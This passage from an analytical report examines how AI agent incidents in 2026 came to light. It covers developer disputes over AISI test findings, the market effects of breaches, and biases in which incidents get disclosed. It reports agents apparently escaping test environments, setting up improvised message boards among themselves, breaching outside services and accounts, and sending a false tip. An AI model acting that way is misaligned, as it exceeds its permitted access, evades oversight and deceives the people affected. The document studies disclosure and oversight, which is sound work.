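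The developers could still dispute what the findings meant. CNN (2026) quotes replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently about AISI's tests. Anthropic said it saw no evidence of an escape from a secure environment and that the tester had used "deliberately permissive conditions". But because AISI had published its account, others could use it. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Someone with access to only one developer could not have made this comparison.

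### Market reaction

No market revealed any of these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the summer's breaches came out, so neither had a listed share price that could fall. Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that any direct effect would have to come through listed partners and investors.

That effect would be hard to see. Suppose a listed company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion. A breach that took 2% off the developer's value would cost the shareholder $4 billion, or 0.13% of its own value, which is well within the normal daily movement of its share price. The lack of a visible reaction therefore doesn't mean that investors thought the breaches were harmless.

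### Incidents missing from the table

All seven incidents became public, so they can't show how often each channel fails. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. No count includes incidents that these sources missed or chose not to publish.

Public reports can give a very distorted picture of incidents if those that affect an outside organisation are more likely to be disclosed. Suppose 100 incidents affect an outside organisation and another 100 stay inside a developer. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second become public, people hear about 65 incidents, 60 of which (92%) affected an outsider. They might conclude that agents rarely misbehave without affecting outsiders, even though half of the incidents stayed inside the developer.

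The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected yet. If an agent sent a false tip in July 2026 and its developer takes ten months to notice, the case won't appear until May 2027. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter, on average, than the delays for all 2026 incidents.

Several disclosures close together can also mean that developers have started looking for incidents. Anthropic apparently discovered its three breaches two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and that admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its old tests. OpenAI's own review found that its agents had accessed a few accounts on other services during other evaluations. Neither discovery shows that agents behaved worse in late July than in April.

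Confidential channels may have worked better than the table suggests. A developer could have warned its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, or sent a regulator a report that led to a fix, without the public hearing about it. Outsiders can't count these successes or the incidents that companies concealed.
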